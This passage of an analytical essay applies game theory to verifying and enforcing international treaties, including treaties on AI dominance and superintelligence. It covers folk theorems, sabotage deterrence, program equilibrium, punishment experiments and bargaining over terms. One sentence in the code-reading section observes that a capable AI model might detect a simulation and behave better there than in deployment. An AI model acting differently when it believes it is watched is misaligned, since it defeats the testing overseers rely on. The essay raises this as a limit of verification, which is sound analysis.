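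Perfect verification would recover that loss. If the alarm always caught a breach and never went off otherwise, a single period of mutual breach would deter any state with a δ of at least 1/2. By breaching, that state would gain 3 now and lose 6 in the next period. Since no state would then breach, the ten would never carry out the punishment and would receive the full 6.

States that could not monitor each other perfectly might prefer a weaker treaty. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times so that its price wars can be shorter or less frequent. Similarly, a ban with a looser limit would leave less to gain from cheating, so the parties could respond to alarms more mildly.

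Green and Porter's cartel struggles partly because the price cannot reveal which firm overproduced, so the firms can only punish everyone. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that noisy signals do much less harm when they help to identify the culprit. Their central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same pattern of public signals as a deviation by the other. If this holds for suitable choices of action, very patient players can again sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff.

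A treaty banning a gas shows why it matters to identify the violator. The parties can tell from rising atmospheric concentrations that somebody is producing the gas, but perhaps not who. They could then respond only by relaxing their own restraint, which would hurt them all. If satellites traced the gas to one country, the others could take trade privileges away from it and share them among themselves. They would sometimes penalise an innocent country, but the others would gain what it lost, so the agreement's total value could stay nearly the same.

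There must be enough different signals to carry this information. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) gives a version of the condition in which the number of possible signals must be at least the two players' total number of actions minus one. Two states that can each comply or breach have four actions in total, so they need at least three signals. An alarm that is either on or off provides only two, so it cannot satisfy the condition, however sensitive it is. For a treaty with imperfect monitoring, it may be better to spend money on finding out who cheated than on making the alarm more sensitive.

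### When one breach can decide everything

So far, a state that breached the treaty still had to face the others afterwards. A decisive breach removes this prospect. Suppose that a breach has a probability q of giving the breaching state permanent dominance, worth W in every later period. If the attempt fails, all ten states breach for ever and it gets 0. A breach is then worth 9 now and qW on average in each later period, so compliance is the better choice only if

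6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + δqW/(1 − δ).

For qW below 6, this rearranges to δ ≥ 3/(9 − qW). If dominance is worth 60 a period, ten times as much as the treaty, a 5 per cent chance of success raises the required δ from 1/3 to 1/2, and an 8 per cent chance raises it to about 0.71. At 10 per cent, qW reaches 6, and only a state that valued the distant future as highly as the present would comply. If qW is above 6, no state would comply, however patient.

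Patience does not help, because dominance is permanent too. A more patient state gives more weight to the benefits it would lose by breaching, but also to the benefits of ruling forever. As δ approaches 1, the one-time payoff of 9 stops mattering, and the state compares 6 a period with qW a period.

The size of W depends on what governments want. In one example from Forethought, two powers can each control 5,000 units of resources under a deal, while a power that fights for everything ends up with either 10,000 or 1. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would break the deal if its chance of winning exceeded about a half. Forethought assumes instead that governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control. Such a government would break the deal only if its chance exceeded about 92 per cent, because the logarithm of 5,000 is about 92 per cent of the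 logarithm of 10,000. How governments value resources may matter more to the treaty's survival than how the treaty is written.

Governments may, however, care more about their position relative to their rivals than about how much they receive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states with no authority above them try to preserve their relative power to stay secure. They describe a "strategic monopoly", in which AI gives one state complete dominance, so that it decides its rivals' fate. AI might make this possible by locating every submarine that carries nuclear missiles, for example, or through a missile defence that stops the other side from striking back. A government that expects a rival to attempt this sooner or later cannot count on receiving 6 for ever, so it has more reason to try first, even if it has no wish to rule anyone.

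The ordinary folk theorem does not cover such cases because it assumes that the players face the same game in every period. In a stochastic game, what players do now can change the game they play next, as when heavy fishing this year leaves fewer fish for next year. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the theorem to many such games. As Fudenberg and Yamamoto explain, Dutta's result applies when no single player can make a change irreversible. Whatever one player does, the others must be able to act so that every situation could eventually recur. Patient players then have little reason to care where they start, because the present situation hardly affects the distant future.

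A decisive breach violates this condition because the others cannot undo its result. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any game played once is equivalent to the first period of a stochastic game that then moves permanently into a second situation. A treaty that one breach could end for good may therefore resemble the ten-state game played once, in which every state breaches.

Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, allow permanent changes, such as a technological breakthrough that lets one firm capture a market for good. They let players act at shorter and shorter intervals, rather than making them more patient, and keep the yearly chance of a breakthrough the same. The outcomes players can sustain then depend on the situation they start in, however quickly they react.

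Their approach suggests a way that fast verification might help. Suppose that a secret project to gain dominance takes two years on average to succeed, is equally likely to succeed at any moment while it runs, and ends as soon as the other states shut it down. The probability that it succeeds within t years is 1 − e^(−t/2). To keep this below the 10 per cent limit, the others must find and stop the project within about eleven weeks. If the project took one month on average, they would have about three days. Perfect verification lets them find the project immediately, but they still need time to stop it. If a breach is complete as soon as it begins, they cannot stop it in time.

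States could also try to ensure that no single breach is decisive. Forethought suggests that two great powers could agree to grow in proportion and retaliate against small deviations, so that neither ever came close to overpowering the other. They might even choose to remain vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each side could still hurt the other, and two AI powers could similarly each leave the other a way to disable its capabilities. Forethought thinks such a balance might still be too fragile, because a state may be able to build up the technology for a breakout in secret. Perfect verification removes the secrecy, but the parties would still have to find a balance in which striking first gave no advantage, and for some technologies there may not be one.

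In the arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project, with means that range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, since such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In the ten-state game, sabotage would lower q. A severe response could also reduce the payoff of a state whose bid failed to below 0. If that payoff were −10 in every later period, the highest q at which very patient states still comply would rise from 0.1 to about 0.23.

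But the rivals have to act before the project succeeds, so they have to judge its purpose from outside. A state that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance would bomb the data centres of a government that had kept the treaty. This would be a needless punishment of the kind Green and Porter describe. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making data centres more transparent and agreeing on clear steps of escalation, both of which would be easier under a treaty with good verification. Sabotage and treaties may therefore support each other, although sabotage alone does not require an agreement.

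### Agents that can read each other's code

AI agents could in principle keep an agreement in a game they play only once, if each could read the others' programs before anyone acted. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and then chooses the player's action.

In the ten-state game, each state could submit a program that complies if the other nine programs are exact copies of it and breaches otherwise. If all ten submit it, they all comply and get 6. If one state submits anything else, the other nine programs breach, and that state gets 0 at best. No state gains by changing its program, and this doesn't depend on the discount factor. Tennenholtz showed that players can use such programs to reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minimax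 payoff. These are nearly the same outcomes as in the folk theorem, but the game doesn't have to be repeated.

Promises that depend on each other can easily become circular. If two states each promise to comply if the other does, they keep their promises whether both comply or neither does. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this problem by giving two players a fixed set of commitment devices whose combined effect is always definite. With these devices, the players can reach every feasible outcome above the minimax payoffs. The commitments are also voluntary, since each player may decline to use a device and play the game as if none existed.

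Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because two versions that work the same way but differ by one comma would each breach the agreement. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program for two players. With a small probability ε, it complies without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain averages about 100 levels.

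This program encourages compliance. Suppose that complying lowers a state's own payoff by 1 and raises the other state's by 3. If the other state complies with probability p, Oesterheld's program complies with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The other state loses 1 and gains 3(1 − ε) by switching from certain breach to certain compliance, so it should comply whenever ε is less than 2/3. A program that always breaches gets compliance from Oesterheld's program only with probability ε. The strategy resembles tit for tat in repeated games, where a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move.

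Reading code could also help against a decisive breach, since the other states would learn of the plan before anyone acted on it. They could then block the attempt or refuse to disarm, neither of which would be possible after a successful breach.

These results require more than perfect verification, which detects only breaches that have already happened. As with treaty-following AI, each party must know that the program it inspected is the one that will act, and that the other government keeps no separate agents or soldiers to do what the program refuses to do. The parties must also be able to use what they read when they inspect a program, which is difficult because an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people cannot interpret as they would ordinary code. Checking whether two models are identical is easy, but rival governments are unlikely to entrust their affairs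 to identical agents. Simulation could handle agents that differ, but a capable model might recognise that it was in a simulation and behave better there than it would in the real world.

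## Who punishes a breach that everyone has seen?

In the ten-state game, the states punish a breach by all abandoning the agreement, and no state loses anything extra by joining in. But the nine states that complied then lose the treaty's benefits, and an irrevocable treaty may not allow them to abandon it. The parties would probably prefer a penalty that hurts only the offender, such as a trade embargo or a military strike.

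Penalties of this kind also hurt whoever imposes them. A state that stops buying a violator's oil has to pay more for oil elsewhere. If the embargo deters the next violation, every party benefits, including those that kept trading. Each state would therefore prefer that others impose the embargo, a problem economists call second-order free-riding. Perfect verification lets the states identify the violator, but it does not make any of them willing to bear the losses from punishing it.

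### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a group that needs only one member to act for the good of all. Suppose any one of n states could punish a breach, and one punisher is enough. The punisher loses c, and every state gains b from the deterrence, with b greater than c. A state would punish the breach if it expected no other state to, since b − c is better than nothing, but if it expected another state to act, it would stay out and keep all of b.

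The states could solve the problem by agreeing on who acts. If they are all alike and cannot agree, there is an equilibrium in which each abstains with the same probability q. A state will leave its choice to chance only if acting and abstaining are equally good. Acting gives b − c for certain. Abstaining gives b unless the other n − 1 states all abstain too, so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or

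(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If punishing costs each state half of what deterrence is worth to it, the chance that nobody punishes is 0.25 with two potential punishers. With nine, as in the ten-state game with one violator, it is (1/2)^(9/8), or about 0.46, and each of the nine acts with a probability of about 8 per cent. Adding more states never raises the chance that nobody acts above a half, but it doesn't help either. Each potential punisher gets b − c on average, the same as if it always punished the violator itself.

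Perfect verification might even make states more hesitant to punish a breach. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) describes an experiment in which people in groups of two or five decided whether to help, with varying information about whether the others knew that help was needed. The bystander effect, in which people help less when more others could help, appeared when everyone knew what everyone else knew. Perfect verification would give treaty members the same shared knowledge of a breach.

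*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports a test of the theory on 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay 25 to recover the money for all of them. Victims acted 47 per cent of the time in pairs and 24 per cent of the time in groups of five. The theory predicted that the chance of at least one victim acting would fall from 75 per cent in pairs to 58 per cent in groups of five, but it stayed about the same. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments tend to confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that larger groups fail more often. The figure of 0.46 may therefore be too pessimistic, if governments behave somewhat like students.

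Groups did better when one victim could punish for 25 and the others had to pay 35. The others mostly waited for the cheaper punisher, who acted 88 per cent of the time in pairs and 73 per cent in groups of five. In the groups of five, this rose to 84 per cent in the last five of the fifteen rounds, as players learned who was expected to punish. A great power might play this part among states, since it can usually bear the losses from an embargo or a military strike more easily. The treaty would then depend on the great power's interests, and the other states would still need a way to punish it for its own breaches.

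### People who pay to punish

People often pay to punish others even when they gain nothing material from it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also see each other's contributions and pay to fine one another. One penalty point cost the punisher one token and cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. The cost per point rose for larger fines.

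When the same four people stayed together, they contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. Punishment also raised contributions, from 3.7 to 11.5, when the groups changed every round and a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same three people in the next one. The fines made everyone poorer at first, but in the final round, groups that had stayed together earned about 20 per cent more with punishment than without it.

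Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated a 2006 experiment, this time with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories. Participants could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other, or one without sanctions. In five laboratories, most people joined the groups with sanctions, and they cooperated and earned more there. The results in the other two laboratories were weaker but still favoured sanctions.

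A larger study, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people and found that punishment often did more harm than good. It measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. In the first set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set, earnings fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance. Punishment's effect on earnings ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 43 per cent gain, depending on the rules. The best predictor of this effect was whether players could talk to each other.

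Fehr and Gächter suggest that players punish because they hate being the "sucker" who contributes while others take advantage. Anger therefore seems to help keep agreements in these experiments, although Hobbes blamed the passions for breaking them. Governments and their voters may well feel the same anger. An AI agent that considered only its state's material interests might not, and would then leave punishment to others whenever it could.

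### Punishing those who do not punish

Under perfect verification, the parties can also see who failed to join in the punishment, and they could treat that failure as a violation. Suppose joining an embargo lowers a state's payoff by 2, while a state that stays out faces an embargo in the next period that lowers its payoff by 6. The state will join if 6δ is at least 2, so its discount factor δ must be at least 1/3.

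States must also enforce the second embargo, and any embargo against those who ignore the second one. A single rule can cover this potentially endless series: every state embargoes any state that broke the treaty or failed to join an embargo the rule required. At every level, a state loses 2 now if it joins the embargo and 6 in the next period if it doesn't, so no state gains by being the only one to stay out.

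The rule can still fail if several states stay out together. If one of the ten states breaks the treaty and four others keep trading with it, the remaining five have five states to punish. Each punisher loses 2 per target, so it would lose 10 to avoid a loss of 6. A state that expects this will not punish either. There is therefore also an equilibrium in which no state punishes the breach or the failure to punish it. Perfect verification does not remove this equilibrium, because it shows states only what the others have done, and each state's decision also depends on what it expects them to do next.

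In the laboratory, people do not reliably follow such a rule. Kiyonari, in *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, found that players very rarely punished non-punishers, although they were fairly willing to reward those who punished. Mathew (2017) points out that when players can punish each other for punishing, many do. But in experiments with students in India and Britain, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) found that bystanders did punish other bystanders who let a cheat go unpunished.

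Some of the difference may come from the rules. Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight* found that letting people punish non-punishers improved cooperation and earnings when everyone could see the full history of who had punished whom and anyone could punish anyone else. Perfect verification would supply that history, but it would not make it possible to punish every state.

An embargo against a large economy costs its trading partners more, and a war against a nuclear power could destroy the states that fight it. If c exceeds b, no state will volunteer. The UN Charter reinforces this problem by letting each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto enforcement measures against itself.

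The proposed treaty against superintelligence has a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues would put it under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and enforce it with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also considered destroying a violator's infrastructure. Two great powers acting together could probably do this to a small state. If one of them broke the treaty, the other would know it had to act, but might decide that the risk of war was worse than the violation.

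Finally, the parties may disagree about how much each owes. Sensors can show that a member sent no ships, but someone must already have decided how many it owed. Members may also be affected unequally: an embargo on a gas exporter might barely affect one and leave another without heating. *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* reviews earlier experiments in which groups with unequal members often cooperated less, even when they could punish each other. Researchers usually attribute this to conflicting ideas of a fair contribution, though the study's own groups cooperated despite them.

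### Known breaches and weak responses

Under Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was treated as having committed an act of war against all the other members, who had to cut off trade with it at once. In 1921, however, the League's Assembly adopted guidelines that let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, the facts were not in doubt. The League's Council found within days that Italy had violated the Covenant, and about fifty governments agreed. They banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped importing Italian goods, but they went on selling it oil. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part. An oil embargo might not have worked without the United States, which was not a League member and could have sold Italy more. Britain and France also hoped to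 keep Italy on their side against Germany, so by punishing it harshly they risked losing its support as well as trade. Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League ended its sanctions in July.

Article 43 of the UN Charter was meant to arrange the means of punishment in advance. In it, members promised to make armed forces available to the Security Council under agreements they would negotiate as soon as possible. By 1947 the permanent members were deadlocked, partly over whether to contribute equal forces, as the Soviet Union wanted, or different forces according to their strengths. No state has concluded such an agreement. The Council has had to rely on volunteers instead, as it did in 1990 when it authorised willing states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

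A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin within weeks, though their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. The British Parliament voted against a military response, and President Barack Obama, who had threatened one, asked Congress for approval. The threat still led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up the stockpile it had declared. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria failed to comply.

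Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later blamed the Syrian government for several further attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017. Russia disputed their findings, vetoed sanctions and blocked the renewal of their mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018, but the Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened. Perfect verification would have removed Russia's grounds for disputing the evidence, but Russia would still have wanted to protect its ally.

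NATO's founding treaty requires less of its members than the League's Covenant did. Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member must take only "such action as it deems necessary". American negotiators wanted this freedom partly to preserve Congress's power to declare war. A member could send a field hospital and claim to have kept its promise, so even a perfect inspector might be unable to tell whether it had shirked. To make the promise more believable, the allies station troops in exposed member states. An attack there would probably kill soldiers from several countries, giving each its own reason to fight.

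### Automatic punishment

If machines imposed the penalties, no government would have to decide whether to take part. AI systems that ran the members' customs offices could raise tariffs on a violator as soon as they detected a breach. Or each state could place a deposit under the control of a treaty AI, which would divide a violator's deposit among the others. The other states would then gain from the punishment instead of losing by it, and the volunteer's dilemma would disappear. In the ten-state game, a state gains 3 by breaching, so immediately losing a deposit worth more than 3 would deter it, however little it cared about the future.

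In 2003 European Union governments suspended proceedings against France and Germany, whose budget deficits were publicly known to exceed the agreed limit. In 2011 the EU tried to make fines nearly automatic by adopting rules under which a fine recommended by the European Commission takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. But the Commission still has to recommend the fine, and in 2016 it proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which the governments accepted.

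A fully automatic system would also remove that step, but the members would have to pay for it before anyone broke the treaty. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested a similar arrangement. Players in groups of five could fine free-riders individually after seeing the contributions, or pay beforehand for "police" to fine them. When players were also fined for contributing without paying for punishment, most of each group chose the police in an average of 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds. In groups where the police were the only option, these extra fines reduced average earnings by about a third, because players had to keep paying even when nobody cheated. No player could stop paying alone without being fined.

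Treaty machines would need chips, electricity, repairs and protection from attack, and each member would prefer the others to provide them. The system might fail because members never agreed on their contributions, as happened with the forces promised under Article 43. Deposits could cover some of the running costs, but somebody would still have to supply the parts. A state that was the only maker of a component might threaten to withhold it whenever it faced punishment.

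The members would also have to decide who could stop the machines. If any one state could, a violator would switch off its own punishment. If several states had to agree to stop them, a violator with enough allies could escape, much as Syria did under Russia's protection. If nobody could stop them, they would carry out a penalty even when every member thought it was a mistake. The machines would also need enough force to overcome the strongest member, so the technicians who maintained them, and anyone who could give those technicians orders, could become more powerful than the governments that signed the treaty.

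## Who chooses which agreement gets enforced?

Machines that can enforce one treaty can usually enforce many others. In the ten-state game as described so far, all ten states agree to comply, and each gets 6 per period. If the treaty instead permanently exempts one state, that state gets 9 per period and the other nine get 5 each. The nine may resent the exemption, but none gains by breaching. A state that breached would get 8 once, then 0 in every later period if all ten abandoned the treaty.

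More generally, if k states comply, each of them gets k − 4 per period, and a state that breaches gets k − 1 once. Compliance is at least as good as breach if (k − 4)/(1 − δ) ≥ k − 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/(k − 1).

| Exempt states | Each exempt state gets | Each complying state gets | Lowest δ that sustains the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.43 |
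| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |

A treaty that exempts five states is worse for everyone than one that exempts none, because even the exempt states get 5 instead of 6. The treaty would still hold if δ were at least 0.75, since the five states that comply would rather get 1 than nothing.

If all ten states are that patient, 638 choices of which states to exempt produce an enforceable treaty. In 176 of these, at most three states are exempt, and no change to the treaty could help one state without hurting another. The same sensors would work for all 638, because they need only a list of the states that must comply.

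### The argument for a hidden sovereign

One could argue from this that a treaty without a ruler still depends on an act of rule:

1. The parties could enforce many different treaties.
2. Verification does not rank these treaties.
3. Some act or process has to pick one of them.
4. Picking permanent terms for everyone is what a sovereign does.

If all four premises are true, somebody acted as a sovereign when the parties settled the terms, even if nobody has given an order since.

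The ten-state game supports the claim that many treaties are enforceable, but only if the states are patient. With a δ of 0.35, only the treaty without exemptions holds. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, similarly found that when two equally powerful states divide the benefits of cooperating, an equal division is the easiest to enforce, because a state with a small share is more tempted to cheat.

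Better verification makes this less of a constraint. Suppose that cooperation produces benefits of 1 per year, and let m be the smaller of the two states' shares. Each state would get a per year while it cheated and would lose c per year if cooperation broke down. Let r be the rate at which the states discount the future, and Δ the time they need to detect a breach and respond. In Fearon's model, the division is enforceable if

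rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − m)].

With a = 2, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, an equal division survives a response delay of almost seven years, while a division that gives everything to one state survives a delay of about four. If the states can respond in less than about four years, they can enforce any division. Perfect verification therefore tends to give them more treaties to choose from.

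Imperfect verification, however, can narrow the choice. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on inspections inside their territory. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. As Fearon explains, each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere. If they could have verified both bans perfectly, they would have had to choose between them on other grounds.

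### Choices without a chooser

People can settle on one of many possible arrangements without anyone choosing it for them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the outcome that stands out to everyone a focal point. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* (2004), Myerson illustrates the idea with strangers sitting in a circle with name tags on. Each writes down one name. If they all write the same name, that person gets $200 and everyone else gets $100; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves.

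The players may well all write the name of the person with the crown. The crown doesn't affect the payments, but it changes what each player expects the others to write. It influences their choices only because they gain by agreeing on a name. If each player instead received $100 every time somebody wrote that player's name, they would all write their own names and ignore the crown.

In the ten-state game, the treaty without exemptions is an obvious focal point because it treats everyone alike and produces the largest total. Real states differ in size and wealth, so they can disagree about what equal treatment means. A treaty on a pollutant could require equal percentage cuts, equal emissions per person or equal costs, and each would favour different countries.

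Choices can also emerge gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that David Hume thought conventions need no promise or explicit agreement. His example was two men in a rowing boat, who fall into the same rhythm because neither can get anywhere otherwise. David Lewis developed the idea in his book *Convention* (1969), which treats conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

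Hume and Lewis show that an order can exist without anyone choosing it. A treaty is harder to explain this way, because somebody has to propose the text that the parties sign. But much of its content can come from convention, as when states write down limits they already observe.

Even a person who chooses for everyone may have little power. Myerson imagines an island where people meet in pairs every day and find a prize. Each can claim it or leave it, and if both claim it, they fight and both lose. In one equilibrium, the islanders fight so often that the prizes are worth nothing to them on average. They do better if a leader announces each morning who may claim what. The leader needs no police, because an islander who expects the other to claim the prize does better by leaving it. The islanders could choose their leader by age, height or a chess tournament. If they stopped expecting one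 another to obey, the leader's announcements would have no effect.

A court can select an outcome in the same way. Libya and Chad fought for years over a desert region called the Aouzou Strip. The International Court of Justice, which has no troops, awarded the strip to Chad in 1994, and Libya withdrew within months.

Myerson's arbitrators can also toss a coin, which gives both sides a fair chance, but this fails if the loser can demand another toss. An irrevocable treaty would make the result final. States would still have little reason to hold a lottery for an exemption. If the ten states drew lots for one exemption, each would get 5.4 on average, less than the 6 it gets when all comply. A lottery would be more useful if the only treaties available were lopsided.

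The economist Kaushik Basu asked why a passenger visiting a city for a day pays the taxi driver after getting out. The driver might start a fight if she refused, but he could also threaten a pedestrian with a fight. Myerson's answer is that the driver and passenger agree that he is owed the money, so both expect him to insist on the fare and her to give way. The driver and the pedestrian share no such expectation. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), Basu applied similar reasoning to law. He argued that a new law is only ink on paper and works by changing what citizens, police and judges expect of one another.

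On this view, a treaty's text resembles the crown. However, a focal point need not be fair. Myerson's island also has an equilibrium in which a bully claims every prize and everyone else gives way, because nobody gains by resisting alone.

### Bargaining over terms that last

When states want different terms, they usually bargain. Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that the main disputes over radio, telecommunications and satellites were about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no party can do better without another doing worse, like the 176 treaties in the ten-state game. Krasner found that states' relative power explained which outcome they reached. States allocated radio frequencies without a world government, and the rules changed as national power shifted.

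Two great powers may have a lot to bargain over. If they care about the order of magnitude of what they control, as Forethought assumes, a guaranteed 100 units of resources is as good to each as an even chance of 10,000 or 1. Both would then prefer to that gamble any division of the 10,000 that gave each of them more than 100, whether it was 5,000 each or 9,800 for one and 200 for the other.

Patience makes treaties easier to enforce, but it can make them harder to agree on. Suppose one of the ten states refuses to sign unless the others exempt it, and nobody gets anything until all ten agree. The exemption would raise its payoff from 6 to 9. If it were sure the others would eventually give in, it would wait n periods for the exemption as long as δⁿ ≥ 2/3. It would wait up to three periods if δ were 0.9, and up to forty if δ were 0.99.

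Fearon analysed this problem with two states that must choose between two deals before they can start to cooperate. Each prefers a different deal, and they get the benefits only when one gives in. Let x and y be the values of the better and worse deal to the first state, and 1 − x and 1 − y their values to the second. Without an agreement, the states lose c₁ and c₂ per year. In the equilibria where they may hold out, neither knows when the other will concede, and if nobody concedes at the start, the expected delay is

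(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If x is 1, y is 0 and both states lose 5 per year without a deal, the expected delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, ten years at 1 per cent and a century at 0.1 per cent. As the discount rate falls, the future benefits of the better deal are worth more today, and conceding later is nearly as good as conceding now.

A permanent treaty is the extreme case. Governments discount an agreement's benefits partly because they are impatient and partly because events may make it irrelevant. If impatience accounts for 2 points of the 10 per cent discount rate and the risk of irrelevance for the other 8, removing that risk would cut the rate to 2 per cent and raise the expected delay before agreement from one year to five. Fearon similarly argues that the longer states expect an international institution's rules to last, the harder it may be to agree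 on them.

Tingley describes a related danger when bargaining strength is shifting. A state that expects to weaken has more reason to fight now if it cares more about the future, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit it once the rival is stronger. A treaty that nobody could renegotiate might remove this danger, but the states would still have to agree on its terms.

Fearon's prediction about delay depends on the kind of bargaining. His model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. Standard models predict that negotiators who know each other's interests and can make any offer will agree immediately, however patient they are. If they are unsure of each other's interests, patience may lead to either long delays or quick settlements. In a large group, a state that holds out also risks being left behind by the others, which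 gives it a reason to settle sooner.

The historical evidence is suggestive but does not test the theory. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. Fearon takes this as a sign that the arms race was partly a contest over who would concede first. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations in the 1960s, governments made their key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements.

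The model bears on the argument for a hidden sovereign because no single state chooses the outcome. In the version where each state is unsure how much the other loses without an agreement, the state that loses less gets the deal it prefers because it can hold out longer, even though it has no authority over the other state.

### A date and a line on the map

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (English text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). These states are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom (*Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. All members must also negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty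 sets no deadline for disarmament.

Inspectors could have worked with a different date. A cut-off of 1 January 1964 would have left out China, which first tested a bomb that October, and one of 1 January 1975 would have included India, which tested a device in 1974. The actual date had the advantages of a focal point because it was clear and matched the facts of the time.

It also suited the states that wrote the text. The National Security Archive's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* shows that the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the disarmament talks in Geneva submitted the draft on 24 August 1967. By then, it was too late for any other state to qualify by testing a bomb.

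The two superpowers still needed other governments to agree, because the treaty could enter into force only after its depositaries (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and forty other states had ratified it. India refused to join and objected to the division of members into two classes. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so this division, originally due to last 25 years, no longer had an end date.

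Portugal and Spain had gone further in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, which divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. Pope Alexander VI had drawn a line in the Atlantic the year before, 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal wanted more room, and the two crowns agreed to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The new line later put part of Brazil on Portugal's side. The Pope had offered a focal point, but Portugal had enough power to bargain for a different one.

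Sailors could not yet measure longitude well, and the two crowns later quarrelled over which could claim the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia. Perfect verification would have settled where the islands lay, but it could not have justified choosing a distance of 370 leagues over one of 100, or dividing inhabited lands between two kingdoms that had not consulted the people living there. Other European rulers had not agreed to the division either, and England and France sent their own expeditions.

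### Founding an order and ruling it

Choosing a treaty's terms does not necessarily make a person or group sovereign. When ten states negotiate and each can refuse to sign, none has final authority over the others. The argument that those who choose the terms are sovereign is more convincing when a few powerful states write them and the rest can only accept them or stay out, as with much of the NPT.

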